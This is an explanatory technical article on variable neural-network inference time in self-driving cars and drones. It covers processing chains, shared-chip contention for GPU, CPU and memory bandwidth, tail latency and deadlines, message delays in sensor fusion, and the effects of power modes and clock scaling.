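# Variable inference time on shared edge computers in self-driving cars and drones

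## The computers that run perception in cars and drones, and their deadlines

An inference is one run of a trained neural network on an input, such as a camera frame, and the time it takes can vary from run to run. Self-driving cars and autonomous drones need many inferences a second to find the road, other traffic and obstacles. They run most of them on an edge computer, which is on board the vehicle or close to it. Several networks share that computer with ordinary software, so a network that finishes in 70 milliseconds on one frame may need three times as long on another. The delay depends on the scene, what else the computer is running, its power settings and its temperature. A result that usually arrives in time can therefore arrive late, while the vehicle keeps moving.

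### From the camera to the brake or the rotor

Most self-driving software is a chain of programs in which each feeds the next. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving*, built one from published algorithms, and its layout is still a good guide. Each camera frame goes to two programs at once: an object detector, which finds vehicles, pedestrians and signals, and a localizer, which works out where the car is. A tracker then matches each detected object with its earlier positions. Sensor fusion combines the results, here by placing the objects and the car in the same three-dimensional coordinates. A motion planner picks a path and a speed, and a control program turns them into steering, throttle and braking. Detection, tracking and localization accounted for more than 94% of the computation in this system. *D3* (Gog, Kalra and colleagues, 2022)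 describes much the same chain, but adds a prediction step before planning, in which a program (often another neural network) forecasts where other road users will be over the next few seconds.

*An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (Saito, Hagura and colleagues, 2026) describes a production electronic control unit (ECU), or onboard car computer, developed by Sony Honda Mobility. The cameras deliver a frame every 33 ms, and the lidar, a laser scanner, delivers a sweep every 50 ms. The software starts a new cycle every 100 ms and labels it with the time of the midpoint of the front camera's exposure. The first block of the perception network extracts features from each camera image, and the second converts them into a single view from above and merges in the lidar and radar data. Ordinary programs then track objects and lanes, map the occupied space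 and add traffic signs recognised by networks on another chip. Finally, a planning network produces a trajectory of 50 points, 0.1 s apart, for the motion controller to follow. The neural networks run on an accelerator, and the tracking, merging and coordination run on general-purpose processor cores.

The chain takes 296 ms on average from exposure to finished plan. Since a new cycle starts every 100 ms, about three frames must be in progress at any moment. The car gets ten plans a second, each based on a view of the road that is already 0.3 s old. On a drone that Wickramasuriya, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Hardware- and Vision-in-the-Loop Validation of Deep Monocular Pose Estimation*, running more copies of the network made position estimates more frequent but also older. One copy gave 4.7 estimates a second, each 0.21 s old, while four staggered copies gave ten a second, each 0.40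 s old.

*Building the Computing System for Autonomous Micromobility Vehicles* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2020) measured an average computing time of 164 ms on the low-speed electric shuttles of the company PerceptIn, almost half of it spent in the camera pipeline before perception started. After planning, the command took about 1 ms to cross the vehicle's data bus, and the mechanical parts took about 19 ms to begin to react.

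Neural networks now handle more of this chain. In the PerceptIn shuttles, only object detection used one; depth, localization and planning relied on older algorithms, and planning made up about 1% of the delay. The Sony Honda computer also uses a network for planning. The next step is to replace the whole chain with a single network that maps raw sensor data to steering, throttle and brake commands. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network* (2026) uses this design. Sony Honda runs a version of both designs. In normal operation, a direct path from the perception network to the trajectory drives the car, while the modular chain checks that path against the route and the traffic rules.

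Drones tend to have a shorter processing chain than cars. The planner in *RiskFly* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has no map and no separate object detector. One network takes a short sequence of depth images and the drone's own motion, divides the field of view into 15 cells, and proposes an end state for each cell, with a score and a predicted collision risk. The software picks the best cell and connects the drone's current state to that cell's end state with a fifth-degree polynomial.

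Drone designs differ in which computer sets the thrust of each rotor. The 0.96 kg quadrotor in *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* (2025) runs all perception and planning on one small computer, which sends velocity commands to a separate flight-controller board. That board keeps the drone level and regulates thrust. Wickramasuriya and colleagues run the flight controller on the same computer as the network.

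### One chip, one memory

The computer in these vehicles is usually built around a system on a chip (SoC), a single piece of silicon with several kinds of processor. The central processing unit (CPU) has a handful of general-purpose cores for the operating system, tracking, fusion and control. The graphics processing unit (GPU) has hundreds or thousands of simpler units that apply the same arithmetic to many numbers at once, which is most of what a neural network needs. Many chips also have more specialized accelerators. NVIDIA (2025) lists two on its DRIVE AGX Thor platform for cars, one for general vision work and one for estimating motion between images. The board also has a separate microcontroller for safety functions.

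All of these processors normally share one main memory. A desktop graphics card has its own memory, but on NVIDIA's SoCs the CPU and the built-in GPU use the same physical memory, according to the company's programming guide *CUDA for Tegra* (2026). The GPU can therefore read a camera frame that the CPU has stored without copying it first. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data that can move between memory and the processors each second, is also a common bottleneck for every task on the chip. DRIVE AGX Thor offers 273 gigabytes per second. The much smaller Jetson Orin Nano, a board with six CPU cores and 1,024 GPU cores for robots and drones, offers 102, according to NVIDIA's *back to school* page.

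Those figures are small compared with what a large network needs. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) puts the weights of one robot-control model with seven billion parameters at roughly 14 gigabytes. Reading them once at 273 gigabytes per second takes about 51 ms, and this type of model rereads them for every element of its output. Incoming sensor data uses the same memory at the same time.

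An aircraft can avoid much of this sharing by giving each function its own computer. Early automated-driving systems similarly spread their work over tens of control units with one function each, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Isolation-aware Scheduling Framework for DNN-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving System*. This isolated the functions well, but the cost became prohibitive once each function needed hardware fit for neural networks. Zhang and colleagues argue that a mass-produced car has to run dozens of networks on one chip.

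Power also limits how much computing hardware a vehicle can carry. A PerceptIn shuttle could drive for 10 hours on a charge without its self-driving equipment and 7.7 hours with it. Yu and colleagues calculated that a second onboard server would reduce driving time by another 0.3 hours when idle, and would leave about 6.5 hours at full load. In a car with a cabin to cool, Lin and colleagues estimated that the extra air conditioning needed to remove the computers' heat nearly doubles the power the computing system consumes. A drone also has to lift its computer and battery, and a quadrotor weighing less than a kilogram has little room for a spare of either.

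Splitting work across chips can also make timing less predictable. The Sony Honda computer has two general-purpose SoCs, each running more than 50 software components, and two chips that only run neural networks. In an early version, the main and auxiliary perception programs together saturated the CPU of one SoC, so the engineers moved the planner to the other. Every plan then had to wait for a transfer between chips whose duration they could not predict. They eventually moved auxiliary perception off the first SoC and the planner back onto it, to keep the whole critical chain on one chip.

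### How engineers measure lateness

Execution time is how long a task takes on the hardware once it has started. End-to-end latency is the time from a sensor reading to the command or plan based on it, including all the waiting in between, and it can be much longer. In the miniature car of *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026), the neural network ran for 2.5 ms of the median 59.5 ms between image and motor signal. Reading out the camera and sending the picture over Wi-Fi took most of the rest. On a full-size car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, He and Shi (2025) found in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* that passing data between programs took 369 ms of an average 522 ms, and in both vehicles a faster neural network would have reduced the latency only slightly.

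A deadline is the latest moment at which a result is still useful or safe, and a result that arrives after it is a deadline miss. Suppose that the deadline is 100 ms and that ten successive frames have these latencies, in milliseconds:

74, 71, 77, 73, 234, 70, 78, 72, 76, 75

The mean is 90 ms, comfortably within the deadline, but one frame in ten took more than twice the time allowed. The median, 74.5 ms, reflects that slow frame even less.

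Engineers look at tail latency, the latency of the slowest runs. They state it as a high percentile such as p99, the value that 99% of runs stay under. Ten runs are too few to estimate p99. Even when p99 is low, a system processing ten frames a second has a slower run every ten seconds on average. Lin and colleagues wanted percentiles as high as 99.99, or the worst case itself. In driving data from Baidu's Apollo system, Gog and colleagues found that p99 latency for perception was 3.3 times the mean, largely because the traffic-light detector's work depended on which camera it used and how many lights were in view. While slow runs kept the processors busy, the system dropped sensor messages that arrived.

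Percentiles do not add up as means do. Slow runs in different programs seldom fall on the same frame, so the sum of the p99s of all the steps usually overstates the p99 of the chain, as Zhang and colleagues observed in their measurements. The total p99 of 1,037 ms that He and Shi give for Autoware is exactly the sum of the p99s of their four stages, so the true value for the whole chain is probably lower.

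Worst-case execution time (WCET) is an upper limit on how long a task takes to run, which engineers either derive by analysing the program and the hardware or estimate from measurements. A later run may be slower than the slowest one recorded, so the 234 ms in the list above shows only that the worst case is at least that long. WCET excludes time spent waiting in a queue, so a limit for the whole chain of tasks has to count that time separately.

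### Which deadline, and how strict

Real-time engineers classify deadlines by the consequences of missing them. A deadline is hard if a single miss counts as a system failure, and aircraft flight controls are the standard example. It is firm if a late result is worthless but an occasional miss is tolerable, and soft if a late result is less useful but not worthless, as with a dashboard display of the car's surroundings.

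Researchers disagree about how strict the deadlines for driving perception are. Lin and colleagues treated them as close to hard, so that processing that misses its deadline has failed, sometimes fatally. Zhang and colleagues place them nearer to firm and require only that the processing chain finish in time with a stated probability. They argue that a separate safety function can bring the car to a controlled stop, though this depends on how reliable that function is. They also argue that a limited hardware budget is better used for redundant algorithms in rare situations than for preventing every timeout.

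The usual deadline is 100 ms from sensor to decision, a convention that Lin and colleagues took from human reaction times and industry practice. A car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) covers 1.5 m in that time. Zhang and colleagues adopt the same limit, but the vehicles with published measurements take longer.

| Vehicle | Span of the measurement | Average | Slow runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerceptIn shuttle (Yu and colleagues) | sensor input to control command | 164 ms | 740 ms, worst case |
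| Sony Honda computer (Saito and colleagues) | camera exposure to finished plan | 296 ms | standard deviation 15 ms |
| Car running Autoware (He and Shi) | sensor data to driving decision | 522 ms | 1,037 ms, sum of the stages' p99s |

The rows cover different spans, so they can't be used to rank the vehicles. Sony Honda set its own budget at 350 ms. Its narrow spread comes from stationary tests and defined scenarios, and Saito and colleagues expect more variation in dense traffic. They give no worst-case execution time for the chain.

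Engineers deal with late inference runs in three main ways. The first is to reserve hardware or time for each critical task, so that nothing else can slow it, and to establish a limit on its worst-case run time. The second is to adjust the computation as conditions change, for instance by switching to a smaller network when time is short. The third is to accept occasional late results, keep them rare, and rely on an independent backup when they occur.

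## How tasks competing for one chip delay each other

### Variation in a network that runs alone

A neural network's execution time varies even when nothing else is running. Liu, Wang and Shi (2022), in *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving*, timed seven perception networks one at a time on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an older NVIDIA board with the same chip as the company's car computer of that generation. They closed all other user programs and turned off automatic clock scaling so that the chip always ran at full speed. LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings, took 82 ms on average, but its slowest run took 282 ms longer than its fastest. More than 95% of its runs finished within 160 ms, and the slowest took about 340 ms. Reserving 340 ms for every run would therefore leave about 180 ms or more unused in over 95% of runs.

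Other networks varied much less. DeepLabv3, which labels every pixel of an image with a category such as road, car or building, averaged 149 ms with a gap of only 19 ms. Most of LaneNet's variation arises after the neural network finishes. The network marks pixels that may belong to a lane, and a CPU program then groups them into lanes and fits a curve to each one. This step, called post-processing, takes longer when there are more pixels to group. Liu, Dong and colleagues found in *Prophet* that a quadratic curve described the relationship, so twice as many candidate pixels can take up to four times as long.

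Some object detectors behave similarly. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies each one. A busy street produces more proposals, and in the 2022 measurements, Faster R-CNN's post-processing time had a correlation of 0.98 with the number of detected objects. YOLOv3, which checks a fixed number of boxes in every image, had a correlation of 0.43. Its runs averaged 173 ms, and the fastest and slowest were 57 ms apart.

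Rain can unexpectedly shorten these times. When Liu, Wang and Shi drew artificial rain onto their road images, the average time of PINet, another lane detector, fell from 229 ms in dry conditions to 190 ms in the heaviest rain. PINet was faster because it found fewer lanes, although they were still in the pictures.

### Waiting for the GPU

Other tasks running in the vehicle add to this variation. Tasks that need the same processor, memory or link slow each other down. This is called contention, and it happens most obviously on the GPU. A program sends work to the GPU as kernels, which are functions that run on many of the GPU's small cores at once, and one inference is a long series of kernels. When two networks send kernels at the same time, the outcome depends on whether the networks belong to the same process, which is a running program with its own private memory.

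Within one process, a programmer can send kernels through several parallel queues, which NVIDIA calls streams. Kernels from different streams can run at the same time if the GPU has room for both. However, Liu, Dong and colleagues point out that the programmer cannot preempt a stream, meaning interrupt its work so that something more urgent can run. If the GPU is full, an urgent kernel has to wait until a running kernel finishes.

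Suppose a detector needs 10 ms of GPU time and must finish within 20 ms of each frame's arrival. Another job holds the GPU for an uninterrupted 30 ms in every 100 ms, and frames arrive at random times in that cycle.

- In 70% of cases the GPU is free, and the detector finishes in 10 ms.
- In the other 30% it has to wait for the rest of the other job, which can be anything from 0 to 30 ms.
- It misses its deadline if it waits more than 10 ms. That happens when the frame arrives during the first 20 ms of the other job, so 20% of runs are late.
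- In one run out of 100 the frame arrives within the first millisecond of the other job, and the detector takes between 39 and 40 ms. The p99 is therefore about 39 ms.

The median is still 10 ms and the mean is 14.5 ms, both well inside the deadline. If one frame arrives per cycle, the GPU is busy only 40% of the time, so monitoring average load would not reveal the problem either.

Halving the detector's run time from 10 ms to 5 ms would let it wait up to 15 ms without missing its deadline, but 15% of its runs would still be late. Splitting the other job into three 10 ms pieces and letting the detector run between them would prevent every miss, because the detector would never wait longer than 10 ms.

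Separate processes share the GPU differently, as *GCAPS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes for NVIDIA's embedded chips, including the Jetson Orin. The driver, the software that controls the GPU, keeps a list of the processes that have GPU work and gives each an equal slice of time in turn. It does not use the priorities that the operating system assigns to processes, and in 2024 NVIDIA offered users no setting for the length of the slices or for a process's priority on the GPU. Each switch between processes takes between 50 and 750 microseconds, mainly because the GPU has to save its registers and flush its caches.

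If the other job in the example belonged to a separate process, and the slices were short, the detector would get about half of the GPU while both had work. It would finish in 20 ms at worst, plus the time spent switching, which would push some runs just past the deadline. A third process with plenty of work would raise the worst case to about 30 ms. So a network with a tight deadline can slow down whenever an unimportant program starts to use the GPU, whatever priority the designers gave the network.

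Time slicing also changes which tasks are delayed. Three processes that each send 10 ms of work at the same moment finish after 10, 20 and 30 ms if the chip runs them one after another, but all finish close to 30 ms if it alternates between them in short slices. This can be hard to diagnose because NVIDIA's profiling tool does not report the switches, and each kernel appears to take longer than it should.

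Liu, Wang and Shi found that CPU priorities barely reduced the variation in YOLOv3's latency when a second network ran beside it. The competing network raised the standard deviation from 2% of the mean to 15%. It was still 14% when they gave YOLOv3 the highest real-time CPU priority in Linux and left the competitor at the ordinary level. PINet's latency did not become more variable (32% alone, 30% with a competitor), probably because its own post-processing already made it so irregular.

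A late run can also make the next one late. Liu, Dong and colleagues noticed that the Linux scheduler does not stop a task that has passed its deadline, so the GPU keeps working on the network's result until it is finished, even though it is no longer useful and newer frames are waiting.

### Waiting for a CPU core

The GPU depends on the CPU for work. A CPU thread, a sequence of instructions that the operating system can place on a core, has to prepare each image, launch the kernels and collect the results. If another program takes the core when the thread needs it, the next kernel can start late and leave the GPU idle. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (2026) describes an extreme case in which several processes had to share a single CPU core. They launched their kernels one after another instead of together, and the GPUs did little. Those servers had several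 GPUs and were very different from a car's computer, but the launch mechanism is the same.

In *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson*, Chakraborty, Tavernier and colleagues (2025) ran several copies of ResNet50, an image classifier, at the same time on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small robot computer. With one or two copies, each inference call took 1 to 2 ms. With four copies it took about 30 times as long, and with eight copies about 70 times. Splitting the GPU equally would account for only a fourfold or eightfold increase, so most of the slowdown needs another explanation.

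The researchers traced the delay largely to the CPU. Only three of the board's six cores took the heavy load, so with four or more copies running, the operating system kept suspending processes, typically for 1 to 2 ms at a time. Some of that time was probably also spent waiting for the GPU. The system also moved processes between cores, and each time they lost the data in the old core's cache, the small fast memory next to it. Each GPU kernel launch added another 20 to 100 microseconds. Execution time stayed stable as long as the number of copies was no more than half the number of cores.

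These multipliers are for a saturated computer, on which every copy ran without pause. A network in a vehicle usually has some idle time between camera frames. The profiling tool also cut throughput by half. Wickramasuriya and colleagues measured a more typical slowdown on a drone in flight. The position-estimating network they tested ran 5.5 times a second alone on a Jetson Orin NX. When the computer also ran the flight controller, a single program that the drone needs to fly, the network ran 4.7 times a second. The average inference took 0.21 s instead of 0.18 s, a modest increase of about a sixth. They attribute the slowdown to competition for the CPU.

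The delay is much larger for a network that runs on the CPU. In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, Swami (2026) ran a GPU version and a CPU version of MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, on a Jetson Orin Nano Super. The aim was to test medical equipment with a 100 ms cycle, the same as the usual deadline for driving. Swami then added programs that kept the CPU, memory, disk and wireless links busy.

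| Load on the computer | GPU version, mean | CPU version, mean | CPU version, p99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 ms | 14.5 ms | 18.6 ms |
| CPU 25% busy | about 10.6 ms | 33.4 ms | 111.4 ms |
| CPU 75% busy | about 10.6 ms | 73.7 ms | 122.1 ms |
| CPU, memory, disk and wireless together | 10.6 ms | 104.0 ms | 165.1 ms |

In the CPU version, tail latency deteriorated first. At 25% load, mean latency had little more than doubled and was still far below the 100 ms limit, but p99 had grown sixfold and exceeded it. The classifications did not change under load, so testing only accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

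The GPU version's inference time hardly changed. This appears to contradict Chakraborty's results, but the difference in workload probably explains it. Chakraborty's copies ran without pauses, while Swami ran MobileNetV2, a very small network, ten times a second, so it needed the GPU only about a tenth of the time. Each inference also required little CPU work, which could run slightly late without a noticeable effect.

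Perception software for cars lies between these two cases, and developers do run into trouble there. In *Inference time becomes longer*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a developer who posts as qiuwen described a DRIVE Orin X computer with 12 CPU cores. The perception program used about two cores and ran several networks with short and stable latency. After the developer started localization, planning and control, which do not use the GPU, total use rose to about eight cores, leaving a third of the CPU free, yet the networks' latency became longer and much less regular. Reserving five cores for perception helped slightly, and memory traffic looked much the same in both cases. The thread ends without a diagnosis or any latency figures, so it is weak evidence about causes, but it does show that spare capacity on average does not guarantee a free core when a kernel has to start.

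### Sharing memory bandwidth

A task can have a CPU core and the whole GPU to itself and still slow down, because it shares memory bandwidth with other tasks. The GPU computes and moves data at the same time, so a kernel's execution time is roughly the larger of two times: its number of operations divided by the rate of computation, and the number of bytes it moves divided by the available bandwidth.

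A kernel with 12 ms of computation and 8 ms of overlapping memory traffic takes 12 ms when it runs alone. If other tasks take half of the memory bandwidth, the traffic takes 16 ms, and so does the kernel. Losing a third of the bandwidth would not slow it, because the traffic would still finish within 12 ms. A kernel with 8 ms of computation and 12 ms of traffic also takes 12 ms alone, but any loss of bandwidth slows it, and losing half doubles its time to 24 ms. Two networks with the same execution time when run alone can therefore slow down by quite different amounts when they compete with the same task.

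In *Contention-Aware GPU Partitioning and Task-to-Partition Allocation for Real-Time Workloads* (2021), Zahaf, Sañudo Olmedo and colleagues tested kernels on a desktop graphics card with 68 groups of cores. Beyond about 40 groups, kernels that mostly moved data stopped getting faster because memory had become the limit, while kernels that mostly computed kept speeding up. The researchers then ran kernels in pairs, giving each half of the GPU's computing resources. The slowest run of a data-heavy kernel took 2.3 ms alone and 5.6 ms beside another data-heavy kernel. Pairing a data-heavy kernel with a compute-heavy one caused much less delay. Dividing up the cores therefore does not eliminate contention for memory. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, which *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) uses to share the GPU on Jetson Orin boards, lets several processes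 run at the same time, but they still share the same memory.

On a system on a chip, programs running on the CPU use that memory too. Ali and Yun (2017), in *Protecting real-time GPU kernels on integrated CPU-GPU SoC platforms*, measured the resulting slowdown on a Jetson TX2, a board from several generations ago. They gave one program sole use of the GPU and ran three copies of another program on otherwise idle CPU cores, each writing continuously through a large array. A GPU program that builds histograms took 3.3 times as long as it did alone. In the rough model, this means it got about 30% of the bandwidth it normally used.

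Ali and Yun chose GPU programs known to be sensitive to memory traffic, none of them neural networks. The array-writing program was also close to the worst case for interference. To reduce the interference, they built BWLOCK++, which limits the CPU's memory traffic while an important GPU kernel is running.

Two years later Farshchi, Huang and Yun (2019), in *Integrating NVIDIA Deep Learning Accelerator (NVDLA) with RISC-V SoC on FireSim*, repeated the test with a real detector, YOLOv3, on a specialized accelerator that NVIDIA also built into its Xavier chips. They simulated a chip that combined this accelerator with four CPU cores. A frame took 133 ms, of which the accelerator accounted for 67 ms. Four array-writing programs then ran on the CPU, and the researchers varied how much data each one wrote:

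- When the data fitted into each core's private cache, the accelerator did not slow down at all, although all four cores were fully occupied.
- When the data spilled into the cache that the whole chip shares, the accelerator took up to 2.1 times as long.
- When the data spilled into main memory, it took up to 2.5 times as long, which would turn 67 ms into about 168 ms.

The CPU was equally busy in all three cases, so this design isolates the effect of memory contention. The middle case also shows a weakness of the rough model, which counts only main-memory bandwidth. Tasks can delay each other in a shared cache, or on the connections leading to it, before they use up that bandwidth. The simulated accelerator had to run at the CPU's clock speed of 3.2 GHz, which may be faster than it would run in a real chip, so the exact factors may not apply to real chips.

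Work on the GPU can also slow tasks on the CPU, and the newest measurements suggest that this may become the bigger problem. In *Ripple*, Zhang and Ma (2026) used a DGX Spark, a desktop computer whose CPU and GPU share one memory with the same nominal bandwidth as NVIDIA's DRIVE AGX Thor. They ran a large language model on the GPU while the CPU ran typical robot tasks, such as mapping nearby obstacles from lidar and estimating distances from two cameras, along with a search through stored data. The CPU tasks took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long as they did alone. In the same test on a server whose GPU has its own memory, the language model did not affect the CPU tasks.

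A language model with eight billion parameters moves about 15 gigabytes of data to produce one token (a word or piece of a word), while none of the robot tasks moved more than 1.6 gigabytes per cycle. The GPU can also have thousands of memory requests waiting at once, and Zhang and Ma found that the chip appears to divide bandwidth between the GPU and CPU according to how many requests each has outstanding. When they restricted the language model to 8 of the GPU's 48 groups of cores, the CPU tasks were still almost as slow. The recurring robot tasks had deadlines of 45 to 70 ms, while the language model needed 69 to 74 ms for a single token. A robot, car or drone that runs a language model on the same chip as its obstacle map would face the same competition for memory bandwidth.

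In one of Swami's tests, a stress program filled up to 90% of the Jetson's memory without slowing the classifier on the GPU. This result doesn't rule out delays from competition for memory bandwidth, because a program can fill memory without moving much data through it. Swami reports how much memory the stress program occupied but not how much bandwidth it used, and a network as small as MobileNetV2 needs little bandwidth. Swami credits the steady GPU times to bandwidth that the chip reserves for the GPU, but the experiment did not test that explanation separately.

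### Old frames and late fusion

Each program in the driving chain passes on its results as messages, which can be delayed. Many research vehicles use ROS (Robot Operating System), a set of software libraries for exchanging messages between programs. The camera program publishes each image, and every program that has subscribed to the camera receives it. According to He and Shi, passing a message between two programs takes five steps: converting the data into the message format, packing it into a string of bytes, sending it, unpacking it and rebuilding it in the form the receiving program needs. All five steps use CPU time, which may already be in short supply.

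Sending an image takes longer when it has more subscribers. The older ROS 1 copies the image for each subscriber and sends the copies one at a time. The newer ROS 2 splits large messages into pieces of at most 64 kilobytes, so a 6.2-megabyte full-HD image becomes nearly a hundred pieces. When Liu, Wang and Shi sent such images to eight subscribers through ROS 2, four received them much later than the other four.

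A queue between two programs can make results old even when every program runs at its normal speed. Suppose a camera delivers 30 frames a second, one every 33 ms, and a network needs 50 ms per frame. The network can process only 20 frames a second, so ten are left over each second. If the queue holds ten frames and discards the oldest when it is full, it fills up in about a second. From then on, the network always starts on a frame that is 300 to 333 ms old. If the queue holds only one frame, that frame is at most 33 ms old. The network processes 20 frames a second in both cases, so an engineer who measures only frame rate won't notice that the longer queue makes the car react about 0.3 s later.

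Running several staggered copies of the drone's network also makes results older, though it produces them more often. Wickramasuriya and colleagues took measurements with one to four copies running alongside the flight controller.

| Copies of the network | Position estimates per second | Average delay of each estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 0.21 s |
| 2 | 8.7 | 0.23 s |
| 3 | 9.0 | 0.33 s |
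| 4 | 10.0 | 0.40 s |

Adding a second copy nearly doubled the rate and barely changed the delay, because one copy could prepare its image while the other used the GPU. After that, the GPU had little spare capacity. In every row, the rate multiplied by the delay equals the number of copies (10.0 × 0.40 = 4, for example), because each copy is always working on exactly one image. Once the rate can no longer rise, every extra copy therefore lengthens the delay. Going from two copies to four gave the drone 15% more estimates, but each estimate was 74% older.

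The longest delays in the published measurements occur during sensor fusion. The fusion program can only combine results that describe the same moment, so it holds incoming messages until it finds a matching set. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) lists three matching rules: one requires identical time stamps, another accepts time stamps that are close together, and the third takes the latest message from each source. Under either of the first two rules, fusion can run no faster than the slowest network, and it is often slower.

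Liu, Dong and colleagues used a workstation to show why tasks sharing a chip delay each other. An object detector, a lane detector and a segmentation network like DeepLabv3 shared one GPU, while a localizer ran on the CPU. The four programs received the same camera images but ran independently, and each skipped the frames it had no time to process.

| Program | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 |
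|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localizer | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Lane detector | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Segmentation | yes | skipped | yes | skipped | yes |
| Object detector | yes | yes | skipped | skipped | yes |
| All four, so fusion is possible | yes | no | no | no | yes |

Segmentation and object detection each processed three frames out of five, but both processed only frames 1 and 5. The lane detector's work on frames 2 to 4 was therefore wasted, and it took GPU time from the two networks that were behind. The overlap shrinks as more networks skip frames. If two networks each process 60% of frames independently, both process the same frame only 36% of the time. With a third such network, all three process the same frame only 22% of the time.

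Individual networks in this experiment mostly took less than 200 ms, but fused results were mostly more than 250 ms apart, and the longest gap exceeded 800 ms. A car at 40 km/h travels almost 9 m in 800 ms. The fusion program also lost 5.4% of its results. *Prophet* reduced the loss to less than 1% by predicting how long each network will take and making the fast ones give way to the slow ones.

Liu, Wang and Shi found even longer gaps on the Jetson AGX Xavier. They ran localization, YOLOv3 and DeepLabv3 together, with a fusion program that accepted results time-stamped within 100 ms of each other. Some results from the two networks arrived almost 4 s after the camera had published the image. The gaps between fused results averaged 773 ms and ranged from 242 ms to over 10 s. Letting the fusion program hold 1,000 messages instead of 100 made the gaps more regular, perhaps because a fast program's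 result was then still in the queue when the slow network's result for the same image arrived.

Both of these systems were research prototypes that ran large networks in full precision without coordinating their programs, and gaps of 10 s would be unacceptable in a car on the road. Sony Honda's production computer coordinates its programs through one shared cycle, and its timing was far more regular, at least under test conditions.

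## How power modes, clock speeds and heat change inference time

Liu, Wang and Shi ran their timing tests with every clock at full speed. A vehicle often can't do that, because faster clocks need more power and produce more heat. Engineers limit the clock speeds in advance by choosing a power mode. Within that limit, software raises and lowers the speeds as the load changes, and if the chip gets too hot, thermal protection reduces them further. The same network can therefore take longer to process the same frame even when no other program is using the chip.

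### What a power mode sets

A power mode is a preset that sets how many CPU cores are active and how fast the CPU, GPU and memory may run. The Jetson AGX Orin, the most powerful board in NVIDIA's Orin series for robots, comes with four standard modes, and users can define their own. *Fulcrum* (Prashanthi, Taluri and colleagues, 2025) reports about 18,000 possible combinations of 12 core counts, 29 CPU speeds, 13 GPU speeds and 4 memory speeds.

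Inference time differs about tenfold between the fastest and slowest power modes. *Fulcrum* tested the image classifier MobileNet in the fastest mode and in a slow mode with 4 active cores, the CPU at 422 MHz, the GPU at 115 MHz and the memory at 665 MHz. *Pagoda* (Prashanthi, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with BERT, a network that processes text.

| Network and batch | Fastest mode | Slow mode |
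|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, 64 images | 102 ms at 39.5 W | 1,026 ms at 14 W |
| BERT, 32 texts | 1,919 ms at 62.2 W | 16,677 ms at 15.6 W |

The GPU runs at up to 1.3 GHz in the fastest mode, about 11 times its speed in the slow mode, which probably explains most of the difference in inference time. A vehicle would rarely use a mode this slow for perception, and it usually processes a few images at a time rather than 64. A single image took 18 ms in the fastest mode.

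A lower power mode doesn't always save energy. Multiplying power by time gives about 4 J per MobileNet batch in the fastest mode and 14 J in the slow one, because the board stays on ten times as long. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) reports the same pattern on a Jetson Orin Nano that measured cucumbers from camera images. Switching from the 15 W mode to the 7 W mode lengthened the job from 183 s to 446 s and raised the energy per cucumber from 42 J to 73 J. Most of the increase came from the power the board draws even when idle. Excluding that idle power, the energy per cucumber was 20 J in the 15 W mode and 23 J in the 7 W mode.

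A vehicle's computer stays on between frames and draws idle power at any clock speed, so slower clocks can save some energy if each frame still finishes on time.

The wattage in a power mode's name is a target that the board can exceed. An operator can set a power cap on a server GPU, and the hardware slows down to stay under it, but Prashanthi and colleagues found no such setting on Jetson boards. In one mode, automatic clock scaling reduced the power drawn by ResNet inference only from 22.15 W to 21.5 W, which was still over a 15 W budget. Meeting a power budget on these boards therefore requires finding a mode in which the particular network stays below it.

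Which clock matters most depends on what limits the network's speed. In the previous section's rough model, a kernel takes as long as the slower of its computation and its memory traffic. Raising the CPU clock when the GPU is the bottleneck therefore uses more power without speeding up the network. The *Pagoda* measurements also showed that the GPU clock affects how much memory bandwidth the GPU can use, as well as how fast it computes. In the same study, matching the clocks to each network's needs cut energy use by up to 15% with little loss of speed.

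Clock scaling changes a chip's clock speeds while it runs. The software that does this, called a governor, slows a processor when it has little to do, which also allows a lower voltage. A processor's power rises with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage, so slowing down a little can save a good deal of power. *Taming Asynchronous CPU-GPU Coupling for Frequency-aware Latency Estimation on Mobile Edge* (Chen, You and colleagues, 2026) points out that the governors on commercial boards aim to save power and don't guarantee latency. A governor that takes deadlines into account must predict how long a network will take to run at each clock speed.

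### Predicting inference time from clock speed

The usual model of a processor's execution time is

T(f) = k/f + b

Here f is the clock speed and T(f) is the time at that speed. The constant k is the amount of work that depends on the clock, measured in clock cycles, so k/f halves when the clock speed doubles. The constant b is the time that does not depend on clock speed. Chen and colleagues count kernel launches, data transfers to and from memory, and waits after cache misses as part of b.

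Two measurements at different clock speeds are enough to find k and b. Suppose a network takes 10 ms at 1 GHz and 18 ms at 0.5 GHz. Halving the clock speed doubles k/f and leaves b unchanged, so the extra 8 ms equals k/f at 1 GHz. Therefore k is 8 ms × 1 GHz, or 8 million cycles, and b is the remaining 2 ms.

If the deadline is 12 ms, k/f can be at most 10 ms, so a governor could slow the GPU by a fifth, to 0.8 GHz, and still finish on time. If a change of power mode then slows the memory and raises b from 2 ms to 3 ms, the network takes 10 + 3 = 13 ms at 0.8 GHz, and every run is late. The GPU would need to run at 0.89 GHz, but a governor that still uses b = 2 ms will keep setting it to 0.8 GHz.

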